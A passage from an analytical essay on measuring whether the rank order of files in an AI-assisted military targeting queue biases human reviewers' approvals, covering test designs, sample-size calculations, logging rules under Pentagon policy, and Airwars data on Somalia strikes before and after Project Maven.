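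Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs many lists, since each has only a few files near the break, and it can't detect blind trust in the file at rank 1. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the break, which is reasonable for a page break on a screen but doubtful for a cut line. Officers who know roughly where the line will fall may push a favored target just above it, and weapons analysts may stop work at the line, leaving the files below it thinner. The JIPTL's cut line also normally comes after validation, so a jump there could reveal an effect only on later decisions, such as which targets the force attacks.

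Software updates also change files' ranks. The old version of the ranking model might put a target at rank 12 and the new one at rank 60. Comparing verdicts before and after the update would be unreliable, because the new version may have used fresh intelligence, and the staff or rules may have changed too.

A fairer test runs both versions on the same files and randomly assigns each reviewer one of the two orders. Of the files that the versions rank far apart, about half will then appear high and half low, for reasons unrelated to their merit. The versions must differ only in how they order the files. If the new version also writes a different summary at the top of each file, the test will mix the effect of the summary with the effect of the order.

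If a language model does the ranking, engineers may not need a second version. Frohmann and colleagues found that a model can keep different items when the same list is reordered. Running the model twice on shuffled input would give two rankings whose differences did not come from new evidence about the targets.

In exercises, investigators can test reviewers on files whose correct verdicts are known. Trainers can show a reviewer the same invented file at rank 5 in one session and at rank 80 several weeks later. They can also plant files with a hidden flaw, an experiment that nobody seems to have run on soldiers. The investigator can then identify which verdicts were wrong, as well as whether verdicts varied with rank.

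A test that uses repeated files is useless if the reviewer remembers them, and one that uses planted files is useless if they look different from the rest, for example because the flawed files are shorter. Planted files don't belong in a live queue, because someone might approve one and send aircraft to a real address.

### How many verdicts would be enough?

Suppose reviewers approve 80% of the files they see near the top and 75% of equally good files they see further down. The number of independent verdicts needed in each group is

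n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For rates of 0.80 and 0.75,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

Smaller effects need far more verdicts.

| Approval falls from 80% to | Verdicts needed in each group |
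|---|---|
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 79% | 25,600 |
| 79.9% | 2.5 million |

The last row shows the effect of a single place in the gradual-decline example, which swapping neighbors could not realistically detect. A small audit that finds no effect is also poor evidence that review is fair. With 200 verdicts in each group, a test would miss a real five-point effect nearly four times out of five.

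US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If each strike had required one new approval and every file had been part of the test, collecting the 2,180 verdicts needed to detect a five-point effect would have taken about a week. Detecting a one-point effect would have taken five months.

The formula assumes independent verdicts, but one reviewer's verdicts tend to resemble each other. A strict reviewer will refuse many files wherever they are on the list. If each reviewer sees only high-ranked or only low-ranked files, the investigator has to multiply n by

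1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same reviewer. With 50 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so the test needs about 3,760 verdicts per group, from about 75 reviewers. Showing every reviewer some files high and others low avoids most of this increase, because a strict reviewer then lowers the approval rates of both groups. But people may differ in how much rank sways them, so ten reviewers would still be too few to represent a whole force.

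### Files that nobody reached

A test that uses only reviewed files can miss the largest effect of rank or get its direction wrong. Suppose 500 files are randomly assigned to the top half of a list and 500 equally good ones to the bottom half. Reviewers open every file in the top half but have time for only 250 in the bottom half, so they choose the ones with the most convincing one-line summaries.

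| | Shown | Opened | Approved | Approved, of those opened | Approved, of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 500 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Bottom half | 500 | 250 | 225 | 90% | 45% |

Among the files that reviewers opened, a low rank seems to raise the chance of approval by 10 percentage points, but among all the files it lowers that chance by 35 points. The second comparison gives the total effect of rank, because the coin flips made the two sets of 500 files comparable, and the opened files stopped being comparable once reviewers chose which ones to open. For the same reason, medical researchers count all patients in their randomly assigned group, including those who never took the drug.

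### Would an effect mean that the verdicts were wrong?

A clear effect in a randomized test would mean that an item's position had changed some verdicts. The changes would not necessarily be for the worse, because rank can carry information that is missing from the file.

In this invented example, the files come from an ordinary ranking, so the targets in the top half may really be better. Blind re-review can help show whether they are. Independent assessors judge a sample of the files without knowing the rank, score or first verdict. One group gets the same file the first reviewer had, and another also gets everything the software used.

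| | Approved, top half | Approved, bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewers, who saw the rank | 85% | 60% |
| Blind assessors with the file only | 75% | 60% |
| Blind assessors with all the sources, if these add nothing | 75% | 60% |
| Blind assessors with all the sources, if these justify the rank | 85% | 60% |

The first reviewers' approval rates differ by 25 points, and the content of the files accounts for 15 of them. If the assessors with all the sources also approve 85% of the top half, the extra sources probably justified the other 10 points. If they approve 75%, the first reviewers gave the rank too much weight. The investigator should also compare the verdicts file by file, because two groups can approve the same share of targets but disagree about which ones.

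The sample must include refused and unopened files, or the assessors could find only wrongful approvals. They also shouldn't know what a later strike hit, since that would make mistakes look more obvious than they were. Their agreement with the first reviewers still wouldn't prove a verdict correct, because if every source relies on the same outdated map, both groups may mistake a school for a headquarters.

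It isn't clear who in the US military would do this work. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Both groups have some of the relevant expertise, though auditing approvals may never have been their job.

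### Does any rule require such a log?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't cover decision-support systems, so it doesn't require a log of what happens in a target queue. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue for widening the directive and defining an autonomous weapon as anything that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether a drone or the software that commands one. A queue with human approval would still fall outside that definition. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might include the queue. A revision would have to choose between these wordings, because they could lead to opposite answers about whether the directive covers Maven.

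The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether a new version covers decision-support systems.

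The memorandum also ordered a classified annex and a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. Its public text doesn't require anyone to log what reviewers see or decide. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines partly as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes, and the Pentagon could base a logging rule on that. CFR, a foreign policy research institute, points out that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Any audit of approval records would therefore probably be internal.

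Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the directive require logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning, and that a named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. They also want the Pentagon to buy only systems that meet monitoring standards. Their proposal would make the software's output easier to audit, but its wording doesn't clearly cover the reviewers' behavior. For example, a complete reasoning trace could show why a target scored 70 without recording that it appeared at rank 41 and that nobody opened it.

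A logging requirement for Maven alone would cover a lot of American targeting. Bondar and Mande report that the Pentagon made Maven a program of record in March 2026, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Air Force Times reports that all branches were to adopt it by September. But the services are also building their own systems, and the requirement would have to apply to those too.

### Somalia before and after Maven

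Outsiders often can't find out whether AI played any part in a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men. A third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

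Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in an AI incident register, recommends documenting AI's role in each targeting decision. International lawyer Jessica Dorsey told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

A strike on February 2, 2024, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A Central Command spokesperson later told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used" in the targeting. That could mean that the investigators had complete records that showed no AI use, or that nobody had recorded whether staff used it.

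Without approval records, researchers have to compare outcomes. Shabibi's investigation used Airwars' data on Somalia, where Manson says Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. The Intercept also published the investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except those in the last row, which are derived from the others.

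| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more than twice as many strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

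Other changes around the same time could each have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

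It is also not public which strikes Maven assisted. Bot Mutiny reports that the investigators concede it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Their narrower finding is sounder: there is no evidence from Somalia to support advocates' claims that Maven reduces harm or makes targeting more accurate. For the same reason, the figures can't show that Maven increased harm.

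The study also can't be used to test whether rank affected approvals. Maven's early models detected objects in drone footage, and nothing in the published account suggests that officers in Somalia approved targets from a ranked list. Even if they had, the totals would look the same whether officers checked every target carefully or approved whatever was at the top.

The death counts are uncertain too. In The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars' minimum death count for Somalia since 2007 was 71, fewer than the 104 it now counts for just four of those years. Airwars may have documented more cases since then or changed its criteria. The official count in 2020 was two. According to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and considered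 two of them credible.

Palantir responded to the 2026 investigation with a general defense of Maven, saying that its technology helps deter war and protect civilians when war comes. The published article included no response from the Pentagon. Similar studies of newer versions of Maven may be harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.
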